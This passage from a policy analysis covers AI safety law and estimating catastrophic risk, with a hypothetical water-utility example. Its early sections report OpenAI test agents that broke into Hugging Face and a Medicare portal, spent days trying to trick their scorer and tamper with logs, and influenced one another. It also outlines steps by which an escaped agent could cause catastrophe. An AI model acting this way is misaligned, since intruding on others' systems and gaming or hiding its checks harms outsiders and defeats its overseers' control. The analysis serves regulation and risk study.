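Some regimes did not apply simply because of when or where the events happened. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. M-25-21 binds US federal agencies, and OpenAI is a private company. Australia had no law requiring a developer to report such an incident, though its government is considering one and may introduce an AI safety bill in 2027.

Legislators can fix gaps like these by making a law take effect earlier or extending it to another country. To see which gaps would remain, we can suppose that every regime had been in force and had covered the place where OpenAI ran its agents.

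### Limits that extending the laws would not remove

The rules for deployers would still have missed both events, because those rules protect people from systems that an organisation has chosen to use on or near them. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and it was running tests and research tasks that are not on any of the lists of dangerous uses.

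Colorado's acts would not have applied because the agents weren't deciding whether anyone got a job or a loan. South Korea's duties fall on businesses that offer an AI product or service, and these agents were neither. Montana's duty starts when a deployer puts AI in control of a facility, so a power station's owner would have no duty under the Act if an outside agent broke into the station's controls.

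The EU's duties for deployers cover listed uses, and a hacking test isn't one. A report would have been required only for a serious incident, and neither event involved a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. If the agents had copied personal data, a regulator could have argued that this infringed rights that EU law protects. The Act also has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These may well cover GPT-5.6 Sol, but they too require reports only of serious incidents.

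M-25-21 might have done more to prevent the intrusion. If a federal agency had run the same agents, it could reasonably have classed them as high-impact, because their actions could affect public safety or critical infrastructure. It would then have had to test its controls, train the people overseeing the agents and, where practicable, install a fail-safe. But the agency could also have certified the work as a pilot, and none of the seven practices requires the agency to report an incident to anyone outside it.

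California's law is the only one that was both in force and written for companies like OpenAI. Its definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on where the harm occurs, so location did not exclude even the Medicare case. The state treats OpenAI as a frontier developer. However, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

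Before the events, the law required OpenAI to have a safety framework but let the company choose its safeguards. Neither event was a catastrophe as the law defines it, since there were no known deaths and no sign of losses approaching $1 billion.

Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion is less clear. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the answer depends on the clause about models that deceive their developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording AGORA reproduces is narrower. It exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Greenblatt reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored them and also tried to tamper with logs.

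The state could therefore argue that there was deception outside an exempt test, but it would still have to show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. OpenAI could reply that agents searching for test answers did not make a catastrophe more likely.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the case had not met the threshold and that the companies had disclosed their incidents voluntarily. In CalMatters' transcript of the exchange, Bauer-Kahan listed deaths, injuries and dollar losses, and neither speaker mentioned the deception clause. OpenAI and the investigators published their reports sixteen days after the hearing, so the office may not have known about the logs when Snow spoke.

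Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the intrusion. It would have required outside audits, and an auditor might have questioned the staff's decision on 27 June to let the test continue. But SB 1047 also covered an incident only if it had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed on the same grounds. The bill's best-known safeguard, a kill switch, would have added little because OpenAI could already stop its tests.

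Ordinary hacking law is also an awkward fit, because it mainly targets people who break in on purpose. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked who should be liable when a model breaks in without a human directing it. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, and Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach was illegal.

### Low harm and near misses

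The small losses can also support the view that the law's thresholds worked properly, because they are meant for disasters and neither event was one. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact of the Medicare breach as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Politico, in a passage the Assembly committee quotes, judged that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques on Hugging Face, though the agents were much faster. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If OpenAI had sent the state a report for each of the 100 organisations it notified, officials might have overlooked the one that mattered.

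That is a good argument for reserving the word "catastrophic" and the heaviest duties for very large harms. It is a weaker argument for the rule on reports, because OpenAI's precautions had little effect on the outcome. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion six days after it ended, and took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. That breach did little damage mainly because the portal held nothing very sensitive.

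Other poorly protected systems are more dangerous. At the same hearing, an Anthropic employee said that intruders had broken into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night in late July. She knew of no AI use in those attacks. The intruders got in because the control equipment was directly reachable from the internet, and an agent looking for a way around an obstacle could find such equipment too.

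To cause a catastrophe, an escaped agent has to get past its developer's controls, avoid notice for long enough, enter someone else's system, and find something there that can kill people or destroy property on a large scale. OpenAI's agents did the first three, and there is no evidence that they came close to the fourth. An event can therefore show how a catastrophe might arise and still fall far below every threshold in these laws. A regulator cannot infer from it how likely the remaining step is.

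Regulators can nevertheless learn from near misses which safeguards failed and which one held, before anyone has died. METR wants independent investigators to establish such facts after an agent seriously misbehaves, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains. The investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months. At present a developer can refuse an investigation or set its limits, as OpenAI did.

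In California, a near miss that doesn't count as a critical safety incident may not appear in any official record. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps to Snow's reading, the first summary could leave out the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI has asked for a wider duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. This would plainly cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare portal one, without requiring developers to report every failed test. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspects that OpenAI also wants to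 hinder its competitors. Even if so, the state could limit the burden by applying the duty only to companies that test models able to break into other people's systems.

Monitoring would matter more than the reporting deadline. In the Medicare case, California's 15 days from discovery would have ended on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen twelve days earlier still. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and the first record of it. The report would also have gone to a state office in the United States, which has no duty to pass it on to Services Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he credited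 this with letting the company warn the New South Wales government of a later breach within 48 hours.

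## Why a small chance of catastrophe is hard to estimate

An organisation deciding how much to spend on a safeguard needs some idea of how likely a catastrophe is, but nobody can work out that probability from a near miss like the Hugging Face intrusion. A hypothetical case with one kind of failure and one safeguard is enough to show the difficulty.

### A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year

Suppose a water utility uses an AI system to set its chlorine dose. The worst failure would poison a city, and the utility's engineers put the total loss at $2 billion, including a sum for the deaths. A separate control system would remove the chance of this failure and cost $200,000 a year. If the utility simply compares the expected loss with the cost, it breaks even when

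probability × $2,000,000,000 = $200,000,

which gives a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. The decision depends almost entirely on which side of that figure the true probability lies.

| Yearly probability of the failure | Expected loss per year | Compared with the safeguard's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $2,000 | One hundredth |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | One tenth |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | Equal |
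| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | Ten times |

The engineers could easily be wrong about the probability by a factor of 1,000, but they are probably not that wrong about the $2 billion. Other details matter much less. If the control system prevented only half of these failures, for example, the break-even probability would rise only to 1 in 5,000.

The utility can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate the probability. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. A utility that rejects the safeguard is in effect assuming that the probability is below 1 in 10,000. This describes the decision fairly, but it doesn't make the assumption any better informed. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar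 Farber (2022) explains that the likelihood of a catastrophe is often hard or impossible to quantify because such events are extremely rare or have never happened.

### Thirty thousand years without a failure

The natural way to estimate the probability of failure is to count failures. Suppose many utilities have run the system for years without one. If each year at each site is an independent trial with failure probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p only if n is large enough to make this chance 5% or less.

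If a system has probability p of failing in a given year, the chance of seeing no failures in n system-years (one system running for one year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an n of roughly 3 divided by p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 system-years without a failure, or a thousand utilities each running one system for thirty years. For 1 in a million, it takes three million. If the record contained one failure, the utilities would need about 47,000 system-years to support the 1 in 10,000 claim.

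A utility's own record is almost no help in estimating its chance of catastrophe. If the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, the utility has a 99% chance of getting through ten years safely. If it is 1 in a million, the chance is 99.999%. Ten safe years are therefore almost no evidence about which probability is correct.

Engineers can get around this by splitting an accident into steps and testing each one. Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous dose in one year out of ten, an alarm misses one dangerous dose in 100, and the operator overlooks one in ten of those the alarm missed. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the engineers can check the alarm with about 300 tests instead of 30,000 years of observation. But this only works if each figure holds in a real accident. If the utility runs its alarm on the same AI model, the flaw that produces the wrong dose may also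 silence the alarm. The probability could then be as high as 1 in 100, with an expected loss of $20 million a year.

Simulation can also help, because a computer can run through thousands of years of operation in a weekend. But a simulation tests only the conditions its designers thought to include, so running it for longer won't reveal a failure nobody has imagined.

### One model at a thousand sites

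Suppose a thousand utilities buy the same AI system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a failure that poisons the city it serves. If the failures are independent, one happens somewhere about every ten years. If they all come from a single flaw in the model that affects every site at once, there are no failures in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and in the remaining year all thousand cities are poisoned.

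The expected loss is $200 million a year whether the failures are independent or come from a shared flaw, but the utilities can learn from experience only if failures are independent. They would then probably see one within a couple of decades and fix its cause. With a shared flaw, thirty years without a failure at a thousand sites amount to thirty trials rather than 30,000, which is only enough to rule out a yearly probability of failure above about 1 in 10.

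Most real systems fall between these extremes. Sensors drift at different times in different places, so a thousand sites provide plenty of independent evidence about sensor drift, but much less about how the model responds to an input it has never received. The computers in the CrowdStrike outage crashed together because they had all received the same file. AI agents can also influence one another. OpenAI's agents did so in the attack on Hugging Face, so they were not separate tests of whether the model attacks outsiders.

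Each failure can also be worse when several utilities fail at once. A city that loses its water supply can usually get tankers from its neighbours, but not if they have lost their supply too. A utility that assesses only its own site would miss this, and it may not know which other utilities use the same model. The developer and the regulator are better placed to find out.

When the developer updates the model, the count starts again, because the old record is for software that the utilities no longer run. If a new version comes out every three months, 120,000 sites would have to run each version without a failure to collect 30,000 system-years before the next release. Some of the old evidence still applies after a small update, but someone has to judge how much, and a small change to the code may alter the model's behaviour unexpectedly. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous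 if attackers find a new way to deceive it.

### What the utility itself can lose

The calculation so far includes the full $2 billion, but the utility won't pay that much. Suppose its assets and insurance total $100 million. After a disaster, it would go bankrupt, its shareholders would lose their investment, and the victims and perhaps taxpayers would bear the remaining $1.9 billion.

| | Society | The utility |
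|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Break-even yearly probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected loss at 1 in 1,000 | $2 million a year | $100,000 a year |

The utility's break-even probability is 20 times as high as society's. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard's expected benefit to society is ten times its cost, but the utility would spend twice as much on it as the expected loss it would avoid. An honest manager who knew the exact probability would still reject the safeguard on financial grounds. This strengthens the case against letting each organisation choose its own tolerance for risk, which NIST's framework allows.

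Limited liability also distorts the choice of safeguards. A shut-off valve that reduced the loss in a failure from $2 billion to $200 million would save society $1.8 billion but save the utility nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it.

A legislature could require the utility to insure against the full $2 billion, so that the premium made it take account of the whole loss. But the insurer would have to set the premium from the same table, where a fair price ranges from $2,000 to $2 million a year. An insurer that underestimated the risk from a flaw shared by a thousand customers might go bankrupt if they all claimed at once.

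### When the largest losses dominate the average

In the example, the only possible serious failure costs exactly $2 billion. Real failures vary in size, so the average loss may depend mostly on a few extreme cases. When it does, the distribution of losses has a fat tail.

One extreme case barely changes the average for human height. Phillips-Robins gives the average American man's height as 5 feet 9 inches and the tallest recorded person's as 8 feet 11 inches. Adding that person to a sample of a thousand men would raise the average by less than a twentieth of an inch.

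Now suppose the utilities have recorded 3,906 AI failures, and that losses ten times as large are only five times as rare.

| Loss per failure | Number of failures | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3,125 | $62.5 million |
| $200,000 | 625 | $125 million |
| $2 million | 125 | $250 million |
| $20 million | 25 | $500 million |
| $200 million | 5 | $1 billion |
| $2 billion | 1 | $2 billion |

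The average failure costs about $1 million, although four in five cost only $20,000. The largest failure accounts for just over half of the total cost. If it hadn't happened yet, the other 3,905 records would average about $500,000, and an analyst couldn't tell from them that this was half the true figure.

The table may also leave out larger failures. If $20 billion failures are possible and follow the same pattern, including them doubles the average again, to about $2 million, and each further row does the same. If losses ten times as large were instead twenty times as rare, each row would add half as much as the one before, and the average would level off. To tell these patterns apart, an analyst would need good data on the biggest failures, which have the fewest examples.

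Fat tails are common outside AI. Phillips-Robins points out that between 1871 and 2021 the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, was 50.3% and the largest fall was 26.4%. If monthly changes had followed a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same average and spread, the largest rise and fall would have been around 16% and 15%. Pandemics, earthquakes and wars also have fat tails. There have been too few large AI accidents to show whether AI failures have them, but there is reason to suspect so because many organisations use the same models, and a flaw in one model can cause failures in many places.

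### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved a result he called the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It concerns cost-benefit analysis when a risk has a fat tail and could destroy nearly everything people have. Climate change was his example, but the mathematics applies to any catastrophe that meets the theorem's assumptions.

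He starts from the standard idea that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. With the degree of risk aversion he considers plausible, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as valuable if it falls to a hundredth. The worst outcomes therefore count for far more than they would if weighted by probability alone.

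Next he supposes that future growth follows a normal distribution. If people knew its spread, extreme falls would be so unlikely that the expected value of an extra future dollar would be finite. But people must estimate the spread from limited observations, and doubt about it makes extremes much more likely. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 3. A fall of more than 6 has a probability of about 1 in a billion if the standard deviation is 1, and about 1 in 44 if it is 3. Allowing for both, the probability is about 1 in 440, which is about two million times as high as if the analyst were certain that the standard deviation was 1.

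Weitzman allows for every possible spread in the same way. Larger falls then become less likely too slowly to offset the growing value of an extra dollar, so the expected value of a dollar in the future is infinite. This is true for any finite number of observations. Taken literally, it means society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst possible future.

Weitzman doesn't take the infinite result literally. He makes it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he ties to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. The result still grows without limit as that minimum falls towards zero. If civilisation is worth 100 times a year's consumption per head, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is worth 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. Nobody knows whether either figure is right, so the finite result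 depends on an arbitrary choice.

The theorem does not apply to the water utility, whose worst failure costs $2 billion. Weitzman excludes losses confined to a small part of society's wealth. The theorem could apply to an AI system that threatened civilisation.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that its assumptions often hold. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), a discussion draft, illustrates the issue with a building code for an earthquake zone. Officials plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of occurring each year and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the analysis with the threshold lowered to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. Usually the best distance soon stops changing much. Under the dismal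 theorem it would keep growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, so no distance would be best.

Nordhaus argues that this happens only if two assumptions both hold. The first is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. He finds this unrealistic because it would require the world to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid, however small the chance of a hit. The second is that the tail is fat enough compared with people's aversion to risk. The published version, Nordhaus (2011), *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, also describes the theorem as holding "under limited conditions".

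To test the second assumption, he looked at falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, and most of the worst came from wars and turmoil in commodity prices. But the tail of the distribution wasn't fat enough to produce an infinite expected value unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally find. This is useful evidence about national disasters but weaker evidence about global ones, because a ruined country can still trade with other countries and receive aid from them.

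Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's probabilities for extreme warming. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles from 22 climate studies. Nordhaus replied that combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty, so averaging their upper estimates makes extreme warming look too likely. Averaging would be correct only if every study had used the same data. As with the thousand water utilities, the estimate depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent.

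Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. Someone who cuts off the tail still has to choose where to cut, and that choice may greatly affect the result, especially when there is little evidence. In his model, the probability of a fall in consumption declines as a power of the fall's size on a logarithmic scale, and the power increases with the evidence. An extra dollar is 100 times as valuable after a fall to 0.1% of present consumption as after a fall to 1%. If the power is 4, the larger fall is about a fifth as probable as the smaller one, so it has about 20 times as much influence on the result. If the power is 30, the larger fall is less probable by a factor of roughly 190,000 and hardly affects the result. There is little evidence about an unprecedented AI catastrophe, so it is probably closer to the first case.

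Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case where the theorem applied, but that analysts should keep looking for one. The exotic possibilities he listed included asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

Even a finite loss can distort an estimate if it is large enough. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whose minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction was $600 trillion. A vendor could use this figure to justify charging $600,000 a year for a safeguard by claiming that it had a 1 in a billion chance each year of preventing extinction. Phillips-Robins answers that the larger the claimed benefit, the more likely the estimate contains an error. He would therefore require officials to give a plausible explanation in words whenever their numbers depend on a tiny probability of a huge loss. This rule would stop the vendor, who has no explanation, but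 would help less with a real danger that nobody yet understands well enough to explain.

### What 272 experts estimated

When researchers can't estimate a risk by counting past cases, they can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

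Researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries from universities, companies, government and civil society, and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. 214 people completed all three rounds.

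On the panel's scale, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. This threshold is far higher than the 50 casualties in the state frontier laws. A disaster that killed 51 people would have been "substantial", two levels below catastrophic, and the water utility's $2 billion loss would have been "severe".

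On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. When the experts assumed that organisations and governments would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates fell for every risk, but five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, as things were | With pragmatic mitigation |
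|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

The drop suggests that experts think ordinary precautions help considerably. But the study described the second scenario in a single sentence, so one expert may have pictured mandatory audits and another a voluntary code. It also didn't cover which precautions work or what they cost.

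### How to read the panel's figures

The percentages can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the joint probability, and they note that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI that helps a terrorist make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

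The figures are averages, which a few high estimates can raise considerably. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10%, although none of them believes that figure. The study found that experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. Farber argues that when two models of a situation have completely different implications, it suggests that people don't understand the situation, and the truth may differ from both. That seems right here too.

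The study also gives margins of error, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. These show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. The 272 experts read the same papers and then each other's answers, so their estimates are not independent.

The estimates may be too high for several reasons. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to volunteer for such a survey. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the researchers could track, only 163 took part. Each expert rated only risks within their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

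The threshold also matters because it equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. Weitzman roughly estimates the value of a life at about a hundred times annual consumption per head, which is several million dollars in a rich country. An expert thinking mainly of financial losses could therefore reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. This suggests that the scale counts total losses from many incidents, whereas the state laws require a single incident.

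### Forecasters' estimates

Forecasters with good track records tend to give lower probabilities than specialists for extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues report estimates from forecasting tournaments of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Part of the gap arises because one tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study used a million. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

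A closer comparison is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's estimates as consistent with such forecasts "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. That is reasonable agreement for events with so little history, but for the water utility, a factor of ten either way is the difference between a safeguard worth a tenth of its cost and one worth ten times its cost.

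It isn't obvious which group to trust. Forecasters have shown that they can judge probabilities well, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years and resemble past events. Specialists know more about how an AI system could fail, but few have had their probabilities tested. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no past cases to count, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The International AI Safety Report, which they cite, catalogues threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. The utility can use this catalogue to decide what to look for, but not to work out the missing failure rate.

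The utility can't use either group's figures in its calculation. Nobody can convert a 10% chance of a global catastrophe over five years, or about 2% a year, into the probability that a particular dosing system poisons a city. The panel's figures are more useful to a government deciding which dangers deserve attention. Saeri and colleagues say a 10% chance would be intolerable under many systems of risk regulation, including those for dams. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the chance of a very large loss would still be 1%.

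### Who the experts thought should act

The panel also rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, because the people who could prevent the harm would not suffer most of it. The water utility has the same problem on a smaller scale.

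They argue that for dangerous capabilities, weapons and similar risks, action by deployers would come too late or be too small to prevent the worst harm. This supports the decision by California, New York and Illinois to regulate developers. The argument applies less well to the dosing system, where the utility decides whether the software can exceed a safe dose. The panel did give deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks, as an extra layer of defence.

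The study can't show how much responsibility a utility should bear, because its list of sectors grouped utilities with shops, transport companies and warehouses. Each expert had to give a single vulnerability rating that covered both a waterworks and a supermarket.

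## How regulators can decide without reliable probabilities

The water utility still has to decide whether to spend $200,000 a year on a separate control system, although its engineers can't say whether the yearly chance of poisoning the city is nearer to 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000. A regulator writing a rule for every utility has the same problem. It can compare costs with benefits, plan for the worst case, set a numerical limit on risk, restrict what the AI can do, or wait and learn from experience. Most of these approaches support requiring a cheap safeguard against a very large loss, but they lead to different decisions when the safeguard is expensive.

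### Break-even tests

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates "pure" uncertainty, where nobody can say anything useful about a probability, from "bounded" uncertainty, where people know only that it lies within some range. When the uncertainty is bounded, a regulator can compare a rule's cost with its benefits at both ends of the range. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should adopt it because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost.

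Suppose the utility's engineers are confident that the probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $2,000 and $2 million a year. A safeguard costing $1,500 a year is worth buying at every probability in the range, and one costing $3 million isn't worth buying at any of them. The control system's cost falls in between, so the range isn't enough to decide whether to buy it, but the engineers only need evidence on whether the probability is above 1 in 10,000.

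Sunstein considers it arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely when the probabilities are unknown, an approach philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. In the utility's case, the result depends on which probabilities the engineers include. If they give equal weight to 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 3,600 and they should buy the control system. If, knowing no more than before, they give equal weight to every probability from 0% to 100%, the average is 50% and the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

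Break-even tests fail when the harm could be anything from nothing to human extinction and nobody can narrow the range. Sunstein accepts this but thinks such cases are rare. Regulators can usually put some bounds on a probability, such as above 1% and below 5%, and those bounds are often enough to reject some of the options.

Some European legal scholars would use cost-benefit analysis to decide which risks are "reasonably foreseeable" and "acceptable" under Article 9 of the AI Act. Under their standard, which comes from negligence law, a provider must keep adding safeguards as long as each one prevents more harm than it costs. They note that the legislators dropped the draft's requirement to reduce risks as far as possible, and that the Act also aims to support innovation. One version of the proposal adds a second step, in which the provider weighs the remaining risk against the system's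 usefulness. The provider could then accept more risk in a medical device than in software for a pleasure boat.

Ebers, who criticises the Act for neglecting benefits, doubts that its text allows providers to weigh usefulness in this way. Catastrophes are harder still, because the provider has to estimate how much harm a safeguard would prevent. Under the proposal, providers would quantify what they can and explain the rest in words. Courts would then ask whether the company had decided in good faith and on enough information, as they do with company directors, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. This test is fair to a careful vendor that was unlucky, but it could also protect one that carefully documented an optimistic guess. On this reading, the vendor of the dosing software would include the control system if it judged the probability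 to be above 1 in 10,000, provided it counted the city's whole loss and not only the part it might have to pay.

### Planning for the worst case

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. For the control system, the table compares maximin with expected value calculated at the lowest probability in the engineers' range.

| | Cost in a year without the failure | Cost in a year with the failure | Expected yearly cost at 1 in 1,000,000 |
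|---|---|---|---|
| No control system | $0 | $2 billion | $2,000 |
| Control system | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Under maximin, the utility buys the control system, because losing $200,000 is better than losing $2 billion. If the probability really is 1 in a million, the utility pays a hundred times the expected loss it avoids. Under maximin, it would still buy the system if it cost $200 million a year.

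As Sunstein explains, the philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only when the person choosing can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could otherwise suffer an unacceptable outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Few people who didn't know the odds would risk the bullet for an extra $50.

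In experiments, people also dislike unknown odds. In a classic one that Farber describes, one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. This is inconsistent, because if they think the second urn has too few red balls, they should be happy to bet on blue there. Farber still thinks the caution is often sensible outside a laboratory, where the urn might also contain green balls.

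In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues for maximin. He was responding to the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who argued that governments shouldn't base policy on AI risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that governments already act on uncertain risks from pandemics and climate change. He thinks regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even when its costs and benefits are uncertain.

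Tokson also argues that experts can roughly estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the chances of three steps: someone builds AI more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, and it displaces us. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess, one AI system deleted data it was supposed to sort quickly, and other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate their habitats.

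These precedents make the steps plausible but don't establish how probable each one is. If policymakers had reliable probabilities, they could calculate an expected loss and wouldn't need maximin. Tokson's argument is more convincing for modest precautions, such as the basic safety requirements in SB 1047, which he supported. He accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it impeded outweighed AI's uncertain harms.

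Sunstein raises three problems with eliminating the worst case, one of which is the cost. Suppose a society faces 20 hazards of unknown probability that might be catastrophic, and 20 that would be very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the harms that will almost certainly happen.

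Maximin can also lead regulators to give up large benefits. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid a fairly small loss. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income.

The precaution may also create an uncertain risk of its own. At the treatment works, a faulty control system could shut off the chlorine and let bacteria through, and the utility may know as little about the probability of that as about the probability of an overdose. If both options could end in disaster, maximin no longer clearly favours the safeguard.

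Sunstein leaves open the use of maximin by regulators. He isn't persuaded by Friedman's argument that people always act as if they had a probability. He points out that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they would give up to avoid it.

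Sunstein compares two options. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours the first. But if the bad outcome is equally likely under both, the second has the higher average unless that likelihood exceeds five in six. Choosing the first therefore makes sense mainly if the difference between −5 and −6 is something like the difference between injury and death. For a possible catastrophe of unknown probability, where waiting would be imprudent, Sunstein thinks "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures" and accepts that people may end up taking too many.

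Farber describes a compromise called α-maxmin, in which officials combine the worst and best plausible estimates:

value of an option = α × worst estimate + (1 − α) × best estimate

The weight α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. Without the control system, the utility's worst estimate is an expected loss of $2 million a year and its best is $2,000. At $200,000, the control system costs less than the weighted average of the two estimates if α is at least about 0.1, so even a fairly optimistic official would buy it. The same official would refuse to pay $1 million. Nobody can prove that a particular α is correct. Farber regards this as an advantage, because elected officials can choose how pessimistic to be instead of leaving the choice inside a technical model.

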